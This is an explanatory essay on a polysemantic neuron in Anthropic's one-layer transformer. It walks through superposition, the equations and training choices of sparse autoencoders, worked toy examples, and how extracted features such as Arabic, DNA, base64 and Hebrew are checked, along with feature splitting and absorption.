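# A polysemantic neuron in a one-layer transformer and its separation by a sparse autoencoder

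## The neuron and how to recognise that it is polysemantic

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, October 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to four seemingly unrelated kinds of text: academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a web browser sends to a server) and Korean. The paper uses it as an example of a polysemantic neuron, which responds to several unrelated kinds of input. A monosemantic neuron responds to one kind.

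The distinction matters for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network by breaking it into components a person can understand. Neurons are the obvious components to try first. If each neuron stood for one thing, a researcher could label them all and then work out how the network operates from the connections between them. Polysemantic neurons prevent this, because when a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible relations that nobody can examine separately. This example comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which also describes a neuron in the vision model InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and not to some subtle property these share.

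Polysemantic neurons seem to be common. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reviews the evidence and notes that GPT-4 could write short explanations capturing more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 of some 307,000 neurons in the older model GPT-2. Some of the rest may follow no pattern at all, rather than several. But *NeuronScope* (2026), which presents a system for describing neurons in three open-source language models, still treats polysemantic neurons as its central problem.

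### The model and its neurons

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. At each token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, and ln 2, or about 0.69, if it was one half.

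The model is a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, with only one layer. It represents each token as a vector of 128 numbers. One attention block mixes information from earlier tokens into that vector, so a full stop in a Korean sentence has a different vector from a full stop in a citation. The vector then goes through an MLP layer of 512 neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the 128 numbers, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise (ReLU). This output is the neuron's activation on the token, and the neuron "fires" when its activation is above zero. The model adds the combined output of the 512 neurons back into the token's vector and uses the updated vector to compute a score for each possible next token.

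Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained this model on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of scientific papers, code, chat logs and other text. They call it "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". Earlier work had given them a way to analyse a one-layer model with attention only, but that method doesn't work on the MLP layer.

One more term is needed. The 512 activations on a token form a point in a space with 512 axes, one for each neuron. A feature is a direction in that space, which is to say a mix of neurons in fixed proportions, and it has its own activation on each token. A feature can lie along one axis, in which case it coincides with a neuron, but it need not. (Bricken and colleagues find their features with a sparse autoencoder, a second small network trained for the purpose.)

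The definition of a feature is less settled. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the last, though they admitted that it is slightly circular. The word "polysemantic" is imprecise too, because whether a neuron responds to one kind of input or several depends on what counts as one kind.

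### Diagnosing a neuron

To diagnose a neuron, a researcher runs the model over a large body of text, records the neuron's activation at every token, and collects the tokens on which it fires, along with a few tokens on either side. This usually produces too much text to read. In the random text that Bricken and colleagues used for one of their tests, the average neuron was active on 46% of tokens. One shortcut is to read only the twenty tokens with the highest activations.

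Top examples can mislead because different kinds of text can activate the same neuron to different levels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that citations activate a neuron up to 6, dialogue up to 4, and Korean and HTTP requests only up to 2. The top twenty examples may then all be citations, and the neuron will seem to detect only citations. Bricken and colleagues report that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic in their top examples but respond to a mix of text at lower activations, and they criticise their own earlier work for relying on top examples. They therefore divided the range between zero and the neuron's highest activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. In the invented case, the Korean text would appear in samples from the lower intervals.

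Low activation intervals also call for some caution, because a weak activation changes the model's output less than a strong one and may be partly noise. A neuron that responds to one kind of text over most of its range and to a mixture just above zero is a much weaker case of polysemanticity than one that starts responding to a different kind of text halfway up its range.

The choice of text can mislead in the same way. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the top sentences for neuron 221 of BERT, a Google language model. The top sentences were about the meaning of songs in a set of questions from the website Quora, historical events introduced by a date in Wikipedia, and characters pulling things out of pockets and briefcases in novels. Across four text collections, the 25 neurons in the study averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each. Directions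 picked at random gave tidy-looking top examples about as often as neurons did, which suggests that a tidy pattern in the top ten is rather weak evidence of what a neuron represents. The warning about narrow samples also applies to the Anthropic model, but the figure of 2.5 does not, because BERT's "neurons" in that study were coordinates of a sentence vector and not ReLU units.

Once the researcher has a fair sample, they look for one description that covers all of it and is still specific, because a description as broad as "text" would fit every neuron. Under the scoring rubric in *Towards Monosemanticity*, the annotator forms an interpretation from the whole range of activations, then rates their confidence in it, how well it fits the most strongly activating tokens and how specific it is.

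Two mistakes at this stage make a neuron look more mixed than it is. One is to overlook a shared word. A neuron that fires on "bank" in articles about rivers and in articles about finance may only be tracking the word, and *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that this was true of most neurons shared between two senses of a word. Citations, dialogue and HTTP requests share few words but plenty of punctuation, so for the four-context neuron, punctuation should be ruled out. The other mistake is to miss what the contexts share because the observer lacks the concept. A commenter on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagined a researcher who knows little thermodynamics studying a direction that tracks entropy. Entropy rises when a system warms up and also when two gases mix, and the researcher, seeing no connection, concludes that the direction must be polysemantic.

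The last step is to look at how the neuron affects the output. This is fairly simple in a one-layer model, because the neuron's effect on the next-token scores is approximately its activation times a fixed list of numbers, called logit weights, with one for each token in the vocabulary. If the neuron really detects citations, the tokens it raises most should be ones that continue citations. A polysemantic neuron has only one list for all its contexts, so it raises the same tokens in the middle of an HTTP request as it does in Korean text, and other neurons have to compensate.

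Bricken and colleagues carry out much of this check on another neuron in the same layer, number 489. It responds to a mixture of languages other than English, and the tokens with the highest logit weights include both Russian and Korean ones. "Polysemantic" seems a better description than "monosemantic for foreign text", because raising the logits of Russian tokens doesn't help in a Korean sentence, and a category as broad as foreign text would not be very specific. The case is less clear, though, than with citations and Korean.

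There is much less evidence about the four-context neuron itself. *Towards Monosemanticity* mentions it twice, in the introduction and in the explanation of polysemanticity, and both times only lists the four kinds of text. Anthropic repeated the list in its public announcement of the work. Neither text gives the neuron's number, the share of its activity that belongs to each context, how the contexts are distributed over its activation range, or its logit weights. The list may also be incomplete. If the four contexts are as described, the claim that the neuron is polysemantic is well supported, because it is hard to think of one description that fits all four and still excludes much other text. Any more detailed claim about the neuron is inferred from other neurons or from theory.

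### Why training would produce such a neuron

The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. Earlier papers, including *Zoom In*, had speculated about this. Elhage and colleagues stated the hypothesis most fully and showed that superposition occurs in small networks trained on artificial data.

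A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with the dimension. A network that uses these directions can store many more features, but the features interfere with one another. When one feature is active, the features that overlap with it appear slightly active as well. A nonlinear step such as ReLU can filter out a small false signal. Several overlapping features active at once are harder to sort out, but this happens less often when the features are rare. Two independent features that each occur on one token in a thousand will coincide on one token in a million.

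Elhage and colleagues trained a model to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions, and it stored more of them when each was present less often. When the features were present most of the time, the model gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

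Kinds of text that exclude each other interfere least when they share a neuron. Bricken and colleagues make this point about neuron 489, noting that a passage is hardly ever in two languages at once, so languages are natural candidates for sharing. The same reasoning plausibly applies to the neuron that responds to Korean, HTTP requests, citations and dialogue, though Bricken and colleagues do not apply it there. Other neurons in the layer can then indicate which of the four is present. For example, if one neuron fires on Korean and HTTP requests, and another on Korean and recipes, both firing together points to Korean.

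Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. If a layer had fewer features than neurons, with feature directions at right angles to each other but rotated away from the neuron axes, each neuron would respond slightly to several features. For this reason, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define superposition by the feature directions rather than the neurons. The directions must overlap, and some decoder must still be able to recover each feature. Rotation is a less natural explanation in an MLP layer, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which puts some pressure on features to line up with neurons.

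Bricken and colleagues had hoped to prevent superposition by training models in which very few neurons were active at a time, and they went as far as allowing only one. With a single active neuron, no feature can be represented by a combination of neurons, yet the neurons were still polysemantic. A toy example shows why. It has four equally common features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one is present at a time, and each is followed by a different token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off, so it can make only two different predictions.

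Suppose the neuron fires on A alone. When it is on, the model predicts A's token with certainty and the loss is zero. When it is off, which is three quarters of the time, the model has to spread its bet over three tokens and loses ln 3. The average is

(1/4) × 0 + (3/4) × ln 3 ≈ 0.82.

Now suppose it fires on both A and B. When it is on, the model splits its bet between two tokens and loses ln 2, and when it is off, it does the same with C and D. The average is

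(1/2) × ln 2 + (1/2) × ln 2 = ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

The second arrangement has the lower loss, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. An on/off signal carries the most information when it is on half the time, and a neuron reserved for one of four features is on less often than that. This result depends on the cross-entropy loss, which language models are trained on. Under mean squared error, the two arrangements can have equal loss.

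Once the neuron has fired, nothing in this toy model can distinguish A from B, so the two are not in superposition under Shi and colleagues' definition. However, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) counts it as a form of superposition when a neuron represents several features that no other neuron represents. Under either definition, a list of the unrelated things that make a neuron fire does not show whether the network can still distinguish them. Superposition is the likelier explanation for the four-context neuron because 511 other neurons in its layer fire alongside it, but evidence for this would have to come from the activity of the whole layer.

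## Splitting the neuron's activity with a sparse autoencoder

A single neuron outputs one number per token, and the same value, such as 3, could come from a citation or a Korean sentence. Bricken and colleagues therefore used a sparse autoencoder to split the whole vector of 512 activations, rather than the four-context neuron alone. A breakdown of any one neuron follows from that split.

In 2022, Lee Sharkey and colleagues at the AI safety lab Conjecture showed in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* that a simple autoencoder can recover features planted in artificial data. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues applied one to larger language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), at about the same time as the Anthropic work.

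### The equations

Call the activation vector on a token x. The autoencoder approximates it as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here b is a baseline vector of 512 numbers, the same for every token. Each dᵢ is the direction of feature i, a vector of 512 numbers with length 1. The number fᵢ is that feature's activation on this token, which is zero or positive. The sum runs over the whole dictionary, but most of the fᵢ should be zero on any one token.

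The encoder, the first half of the autoencoder, computes the activations:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

For each feature, it subtracts the baseline from x and then does what a neuron does, with the list wᵢ as the weights, cᵢ as the constant and the layer's 512 activations as the input. The decoder then rebuilds x from the activations using the first equation. Training adjusts b and all the dᵢ, wᵢ and cᵢ to minimise the average, over many tokens, of

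‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

where x̂ is the rebuilt vector. The first term is the squared error, added up over the neurons. (Bricken and colleagues average it instead, which only changes the scale of λ.) The second term is a penalty on the sum of the feature activations, and λ is a number the researcher picks to set how heavily it counts. Nothing in this procedure refers to Korean or citations. Those words come in only when a person reads what the features respond to.

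A penalty on the sum of the activations should lead to few active features, because a single feature aligned with a vector can rebuild it with a smaller sum than several features can. Suppose a layer has three neurons and some Korean text produces the vector (3, 4, 0). A dictionary made of the three neuron axes can rebuild it perfectly with activations of 3 and 4, which add up to 7, while a dictionary containing the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) can do it with one activation of 5. No combination of unit-length directions can rebuild a vector of length 5 with activations that add up to less than 5, and only a feature pointing in the vector's exact direction reaches that minimum. If this vector occurs often enough, the penalty favors giving it its own feature.

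The argument depends on the directions having length 1. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the directions longer. Doubling dᵢ and halving fᵢ, for example, leaves the rebuilt vector unchanged but halves the penalty on fᵢ.

The penalty also makes the autoencoder systematically underestimate how active its features are. A commenter on the Conjecture report gave the example of a single feature that should output 2, with λ equal to 1. The loss is (2 − f)² + f, which is smallest at f = 1.5. More generally, a feature that is active by itself comes out too low by λ/2.

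### Reading one neuron through the dictionary

The first equation is really 512 equations, one for each neuron. The one for neuron n is

xₙ ≈ bₙ + Σ fᵢdᵢ[n]

where dᵢ[n] is the nth entry of feature i's direction. The entry is fixed after training, while fᵢ changes from token to token. Their product is the amount that feature i contributes to neuron n on this token.

To split the neuron's activity, a researcher takes the tokens on which it fires, computes the products and ranks them. If one feature has the largest product on Korean tokens and another on citations, the dictionary has separated contexts that the neuron mixes.

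Some of the products may be negative. Bricken and colleagues describe a feature for Arabic script whose three largest entries by magnitude are all negative, so it lowers the rebuilt activations of those neurons when it is active. A large positive product may be partly cancelled by negative ones, so both ends of the ranking are worth checking. The neuron fires because of its own input weights, and the encoder computes the features afterwards from the neurons' activations, so the breakdown is arithmetic rather than a causal explanation.

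The ranking would probably have more than four entries. Neel Nanda's *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023) repeated the experiment on another one-layer model. Excluding extremely rare features, about 92% were spread over many neurons, and only about 4% lay mostly along one. Anders's *How polysemantic can one neuron be?* (2024) studied a two-layer model trained on simple stories and found one neuron that was the main component of over 400 features. Bricken and colleagues published no ranking for the four-context neuron, so we don't know whether its activity would split neatly into citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean.

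### An invented example with three neurons

The following example is invented, with numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Three neurons represent four features, and the baseline b and the constants cᵢ are all zero.

| Feature | Direction dᵢ | Strength | Activation vector | Encoder weights wᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5 | (3, 4, 0) | (0, 1.25, −1.25) |
| Citation | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 5 | (3, 0, 4) | (0, −1.25, 1.25) |
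| Dialogue | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | (3, 0, 0) | (1, −0.75, −0.75) |
| HTTP | (1/3, 2/3, 2/3) | 9 | (3, 6, 6) | (−1.5, 1.125, 1.125) |

Neuron 1 outputs 3 in every row, so it cannot distinguish the four contexts. The other two neurons can. Given the Korean vector (3, 4, 0), the encoder computes

- Korean: 1.25 × 4 = 5
- Citation: −1.25 × 4 = −5, which ReLU turns into 0
- Dialogue: 3 − 0.75 × 4 = 0
- HTTP: −1.5 × 3 + 1.125 × 4 = 0

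Only the Korean feature is active, at its correct strength of 5, and it contributes 5 × 0.6 = 3 to neuron 1. Each of the other three vectors also activates only its own feature, at the correct strength.

Suppose that Korean and citation occur together, each at strength 5, perhaps in the reference list of a Korean paper. The activation vector is the sum (3, 4, 0) + (3, 0, 4) = (6, 4, 4). The Korean and citation weights each give 5 − 5 = 0. Dialogue gives 6 − 6 = 0 and HTTP gives −9 + 9 = 0, so all four outputs are zero even though all three neurons are firing.

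A better encoder would not solve the problem. HTTP at strength 6 and dialogue at strength 4 add up to (2, 4, 4) + (4, 0, 0), which is also (6, 4, 4). Both explanations use two features with activations that sum to 10, so the penalty doesn't favour either, and the vector doesn't contain the information needed to choose between them.

This is why the method needs sparse features. Three neurons are enough to tell the four features apart as long as only one is active at a time. Rare features seldom coincide, so if Korean and citation were both rare, the confusing combination would add little to the training loss. A layer with 512 neurons can keep several simultaneous features apart, but the same kind of ambiguity returns if too many are active at once.

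### The training choices

Bricken and colleagues ran their transformer on 40 million passages from the Pile and saved the activation vectors of 250 tokens from each. They shuffled these 10 billion vectors so that each training batch mixed many passages. They then trained the autoencoder on about 8 billion of them, without using any twice. In their subjective judgment, more data made the features "sharper".

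Rare features are one reason to expect this. A feature that occurs on one token in a million appears about 8,000 times in 8 billion vectors but only about ten times in 10 million, the training set size that Robert Huben's *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023) gives for the autoencoders of Cunningham and colleagues. Newer evidence comes from larger language models. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million vectors with a reference trained on 500 million. The smaller runs often reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the reference, but most of their features were different from the reference's. In one Google model, 2% of features closely matched a feature in the reference at 5 million vectors, and 29% did at 50 million. If this carries over to the Anthropic model, an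 autoencoder's reconstruction error can get close to its final value long before its features settle.

Nobody knew how many features to look for, so Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes, from 512 features, one per neuron, to 131,072. Most of their analysis uses a run with 4,096 features, which they label A/1. Even this medium-sized dictionary has about 4.2 million encoder and decoder weights, some 32 times as many as the MLP layer it is supposed to explain. In the artificial data of the Conjecture report, where the true number was known, a dictionary up to eight times too large still recovered nearly all the features. A real language model offers no such answer key. The larger dictionaries in the Anthropic work kept turning up more features, and rarer ones, so 4,096 was probably too few to cover everything in the layer. (Larger dictionaries also divide broad features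 into narrower ones, which is known as feature splitting.)

Another choice was to let the encoder weights wᵢ differ from the directions dᵢ. Cunningham and colleagues "tied" the two, partly because they expected the direction that detects a feature to be about the same as the one that defines it, and partly because tying halves the memory needed. Tying would fail in the three-neuron example. The dialogue direction is (1, 0, 0), and an encoder with those weights would just copy neuron 1, which is 3 in all four contexts. The encoder needs negative weights on neurons 2 and 3 to rule out the other features. Similarly, Bricken and colleagues saw that features with closely related directions in their trained autoencoders had encoder weights that were further apart, which helped to distinguish them. Nanda measured the cosine similarity between features' encoder weights and their directions, which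 is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, and found a median of 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues noticed that tying gave worse results on MLP layers, though not on the main vector that passes between a transformer's layers, which they mostly studied.

Features can also die during training. If a feature's encoder gives a negative total on every token, ReLU always outputs zero and passes back no gradient that could revive the feature. Bricken and colleagues addressed this by "resampling" dead features. At four points in the first tenth of training, they looked for features that had not fired on roughly the last 100 million vectors. For each, they drew an activation vector at random, strongly favouring those the autoencoder was rebuilding badly, and pointed both the feature's direction and its encoder weights along it. They made the new encoder weights small so that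 the revived feature would fire weakly at first and not disturb the rest.

The last choice is the most debatable. Established methods for this problem search for the best set of activations separately for each vector, while the autoencoder computes them in a single step. Bricken and colleagues tried several of these methods but preferred the autoencoder, both because it can handle billions of vectors and because a stronger method might find features that the model itself has no way to use. Finding the sparsest solution exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case, and the transformer is certainly not doing it. The encoder performs the same operation as an MLP layer, so if it can pick out a feature, the model plausibly could too.

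I expect this to remove some spurious features, but it can't guarantee that the model uses the ones that remain, because the autoencoder gets no information about what happens to the activations afterwards.

An MLP layer usually has more neurons than there are entries in the vector it feeds into, so much of its activity cannot affect the output, as Nanda notes. In the Anthropic model, 512 neurons feed into a vector of 128 numbers, so at least 384 of the 512 dimensions have no effect on the predictions. The autoencoder still uses capacity to reconstruct them.

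### Dead features and recovered loss

Of the 4,096 features in A/1, 168 were dead, meaning they fired on none of 100 million test tokens. Another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. Bricken and colleagues excluded both groups from their later analysis, leaving 3,636 features.

Almost none of the ultra-rare features made sense to a reader, though they might have been the most interesting ones if they had stood for rare concepts. They were a much bigger problem in Nanda's replication, where about 60% of the features fell into a similar group, though with a looser cutoff of one token in 10,000 and a simpler resampling method. The encoder weights of these features nearly all pointed in the same direction, and a second autoencoder with a different random starting point learned that direction again. Nanda took this as a sign that the direction was a real property of the transformer.

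Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) gives the more mundane explanation that these are probably features the penalty was killing off before they learned to represent anything useful. Whenever such a feature fires, training pushes its activation down, and its weights shrink towards zero on all but a few neurons, which are barely active on any text. After the encoder subtracts the baseline, these neurons supply a nearly constant input, so a weight of the opposite sign works like a lower cᵢ and helps keep the feature silent. The same few neurons can help silence every dying feature, which would explain why the features all line up, and why this happens again in a second run.

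To measure how much of the layer the dictionary captures, Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the rebuilt ones and let the model predict the next token as usual. They compared the resulting loss with the loss when all 512 activations are set to zero:

share recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with rebuilt activations) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

For example, if the loss were 5.00 with the activations set to zero, 4.00 with the original activations and 4.21 with the rebuilt ones, the share recovered would be (5.00 − 4.21) / (5.00 − 4.00), or 79%. The reported share for A/1 is also 79%. The paper's largest dictionary, with 131,072 features, recovered 94.5%.

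They advise taking these figures "with a significant grain of salt". They expect a long tail of rare features that each reduce the loss only a little, so the unrecovered 21% of the loss may correspond to far more than a fifth of the features. Features can also help recover the loss without being understandable, and some in A/1 are not understandable or may still be polysemantic at low activations.

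The comparison with zeros also makes any replacement look good, because a model trained with an MLP layer may do especially badly when all its activations are set to zero. Nanda's autoencoder recovered 92% on this measure, but replacing every neuron's activation with its average, which carries no information about the text, already recovered 25%. With that as the baseline, 92% becomes about 89%. Nobody has reported the equivalent baseline for the Anthropic model, but if it were also 25%, the 79% would become 72%. This figure describes the whole layer, so the dictionary could reconstruct the four-context neuron much better or much worse than that.

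A higher percentage is not always an improvement, either. Anthropic later suspected that the penalty was reducing the recovered loss by making activations too small, and tried a penalty that levels off for strongly active features. The new autoencoders recovered more of the loss for the same number of active features. But they had many more features that fired very often, some on over 10% of tokens, and people found the features much harder to interpret. Several attempts to fix this failed, and the team put the idea aside.

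## Checking the features that come out

A sparse autoencoder produces a dictionary whether or not its features mean anything, so the features need checking. Bricken and colleagues tried to establish five things about each feature they studied closely:

1. Specificity: when the feature fires, the context it is supposed to detect is usually present.
2. Sensitivity: when the context is present, the feature usually fires.
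3. Downstream effect: the feature changes the model's predictions in a way that suits the context.
4. Not a neuron: no single neuron does the same job.
5. Universality: a similar feature turns up in a second model trained from another random seed.

Bricken and colleagues ran these tests in detail on features for Arabic script, DNA sequences, base64 (a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and two symbols) and Hebrew, but not on features for any of the four-context neuron's own contexts. They say they cherry-picked these features because a simple program can recognise each context from its characters. The same method would work for Korean, which has its own alphabet, but it's hard to see how it could work for dialogue.

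*Towards Monosemanticity* tests specificity most carefully, because that is the test that bears on polysemanticity. A feature that fires on only half of all Arabic text, and on nothing else, is incomplete but not polysemantic.

### The Arabic feature

Feature 3450 of the dictionary A/1, written A/1/3450, fires on Arabic, Farsi, Urdu and possibly other languages in Arabic script. To test it without reading millions of examples, Bricken and colleagues gave each piece of text s a score:

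log(P(s | Arabic) / P(s))

The score is positive if s is more likely in Arabic script than in the data as a whole. By Bayes' rule, it equals ln(P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic)), which is easier to compute. P(Arabic | s) is set to 1 if every character in s belongs to the Arabic blocks of Unicode, and to 10⁻¹⁰ otherwise. About 0.13% of the training tokens are Arabic, so a purely Arabic string scores ln(1/0.0013), or about 6.6, and a string with at least one non-Arabic character scores about −16.4. Each token's score is the highest among several strings ending at that token.

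**Specificity.** Arabic script makes up 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires, over 600 times its share of the data. The percentage ranges from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% at activations above 5. Some of the apparent errors may come from the score, which counts spaces and punctuation as non-Arabic even in the middle of an Arabic sentence.

**Sensitivity.** Over 40 million tokens, the feature's activation has a high correlation (0.74) with the Arabic score, but the feature clearly misses some Arabic text. In a random sample, it failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic counterpart of "the". When the tokenizer splits an Arabic character into two tokens, the feature also tends to fire only on the second.

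**Downstream effect.** The autoencoder's training doesn't use the model's predictions, so a sensible effect on those predictions is independent evidence that the model uses the feature. Most of the feature's logit weights are close to zero, but a small, separate group of much higher weights belongs to Arabic characters and tokens that form parts of them. Logit weights alone could overstate the effect, for example if the feature fired only where other features had already made Arabic tokens very unlikely.

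Bricken and colleagues therefore ablated the feature. They ran a passage through the model up to the MLP layer, subtracted the feature's contribution, fᵢdᵢ, from the activation vector at every token, and then ran the rest of the model. They compared the probability of each actual next token with and without the feature. In the examples they show, removing the feature made Arabic tokens less likely, especially where the feature had been strongly active. The only tokens that became more likely were punctuation marks that other scripts also use.

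They also fixed the feature at its highest observed value while the model continued the text "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10", which has an obvious continuation. The text it produced matched the feature's interpretation. Ablation shows that the model relies on the feature in real Arabic text. This test shows that the feature can also push the model towards Arabic script when the prompt contains no Arabic. The forced activation is artificial, though, since the feature would normally be off after a list of numbers.

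**The feature is not a single neuron.** Its direction has 27 neurons with coefficients of at least 0.1 in magnitude, whereas a direction spread evenly over all 512 neurons would have coefficients of about 0.044. The contributions of many neurons could still cancel out and leave one that behaves like the feature, so Bricken and colleagues also looked for the neuron whose activations correlate best with it. They found neuron 489, which responds to a mixture of non-English languages, with Arabic making up only a small part of its activity. They also searched the top twenty examples of every neuron and found a single Arabic example, in a neuron whose other examples were nearly all English.

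**Universality.** The second transformer, B, had the same architecture and training data as A but a different random seed. Its dictionary contains a feature, B/1/1334, whose activations correlate at 0.91 with those of A/1/3450. The two features' logit weights correlate at only 0.23. Bricken and colleagues attribute the lower correlation to interference. Both features strongly raise the logits of Arabic tokens, but they also have small, fairly random effects on thousands of other tokens, and these small effects dominate the correlation.

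Across the whole dictionary, the median correlation between a feature in A and its best match in B is 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The DNA, base64 and Hebrew features correlate with their best matches at 0.92, 0.85 and 0.92, so all four hand-picked features are more reproducible than the typical one.

Later work weakens the case for universality. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) kept the language model and the data fixed and changed only the autoencoder's random seed. With dictionaries of 131,000 features for an MLP layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, autoencoders trained from different seeds shared only 30% of their features. Autoencoders with ReLU and a penalty on the sum of activations, like Anthropic's, were more stable across seeds than a newer type.

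But a feature without a match isn't necessarily noise. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that unstable features have little effect on the model individually, but that groups of them can span the same low-dimensional region in every run, even though each run divides that region differently. If a Korean feature had no counterpart in model B, it would be worth checking whether several features in B together cover the same text.

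### What the other three features add

The DNA feature, A/1/2937, shows that the scores used to check features can themselves be wrong. The DNA score only counts unbroken strings of A, T, C and G. In a sample of cases where the feature and the score disagreed, all but two of the feature's apparent errors did involve DNA. For example, the score missed "TGG AGT" because of the space. It also missed the end of "5'-", a prefix that often comes before a sequence, where the feature was helping the model predict the letters that followed.

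For base64, the correlation between the score and the feature is only 0.38. Bricken and colleagues think this is mostly because the score is too broad. It also picks up hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature. A low correlation can therefore mean a bad feature or a bad definition of the context, and someone has to read the examples where the score and the feature differ to find out which.

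The Hebrew feature has a correlation of 0.55 with its score. Another feature, which fires on the first half of a split Hebrew character, picks up some of what it misses. The neuron closest to the Hebrew feature is again number 489, though the correlation is only 0.1. One polysemantic neuron is therefore the nearest match for two features that each respond mainly to one script, which is the kind of result one would hope for with the four-context neuron.

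### How a split can go wrong

Weak activations that don't fit a feature's description are a warning sign. When the Arabic feature is barely active, 75% of the tokens it responds to don't count as Arabic. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a learned direction may be at a slight angle to the ideal one. Other features would then cause small false activations, but the intended context would still account for most of the strongest activations.

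A feature can also be clearly polysemantic. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, describe one from a dictionary of 4,096 features for an embedding model, which turns a whole text into a single vector. The feature fires on "transform" in mathematics and on questions about autobots, the robots in the Transformers films. A dictionary of 131,072 features has separate features for the two meanings.

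Something similar may be happening in the Anthropic model. The Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a feature for the word "God" that makes the tokens "bless", "forbid" and "-zilla" more likely, and suggests that a larger dictionary might split it into separate features for religion and Godzilla.

Base64 is the best-documented case of feature splitting. The dictionary with 512 features has one base64 feature, which seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. The dictionary with 4,096 features has three, one of which fires more on letters and another more on digits. The dictionary with 16,384 features has many more base64 features.

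Digits have a separate feature because the tokenizer merges neighbouring digits, so "89" becomes one token instead of two. If the current token is a single digit, the next one can't start with a digit, so the digit feature has much lower logit weights for digits. The remaining feature puzzled Bricken and colleagues until they noticed that it responds to base64 strings that decode to ordinary text. One token it particularly favours, "ICAgICAg", decodes to six spaces.

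Splits like these do little harm, because each resulting feature still has a description. The splits may not form a tree, since features can also merge as the dictionary grows, but a researcher can usually work out which features belong together.

### Feature absorption

A gap in where a feature fires is more troublesome when the feature's description gives no reason to expect it. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features for a word's first letter in Google's Gemma 2 2B. One feature seemed to mean "starts with S", but it didn't fire on "short". A feature for "short" fired instead.

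The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" have directions p and c at right angles, each with an intended activation of 1. On the word "short", the vector to rebuild is p + c. Two separate features can rebuild it with a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature with the direction (p + c)/√2 can rebuild it with a penalty of √2 ≈ 1.41, provided the general "starts with S" feature stays off. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the single feature. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one.

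This works because "short" always starts with S. If c sometimes occurred without p, the combined direction would rebuild those cases badly. Chanin and colleagues tested this with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them. When a specific feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the autoencoder's latent for the general feature stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present.

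They also checked that the real "short" feature carries information about the letter S. The feature's direction overlaps with the "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as much as the main feature's does, but the feature fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Ablating it had a large effect on the model's ability to name the first letter, but the effect was no longer significant once they removed the S component from the feature's direction.

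The Arabic prefix "al-" looks a lot like a case of absorption, because another Arabic feature, A/1/3134, fires exactly where A/1/3450 fails to. But the two features may simply have divided Arabic between them, as the base64 features did. To establish absorption, one would have to show that A/1/3134 includes the general Arabic direction and that this part of it affects the predictions. Bricken and colleagues published before anyone had described absorption and didn't run this test. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they examined, including ones with the same kind of penalty as Anthropic's, so A/1 probably has it too.

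It is less clear whether larger dictionaries help. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in larger and sparser dictionaries, and concluded that adjusting size and sparsity wouldn't be enough to solve it. Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. In their two embedding models, about 70% of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had a close match in every larger one, up to 131,072. Detection of words starting with "a" got worse as the dictionary grew, then recovered at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active features per text as the largest ones, which suggests that it was caused by too strict a limit on active features.

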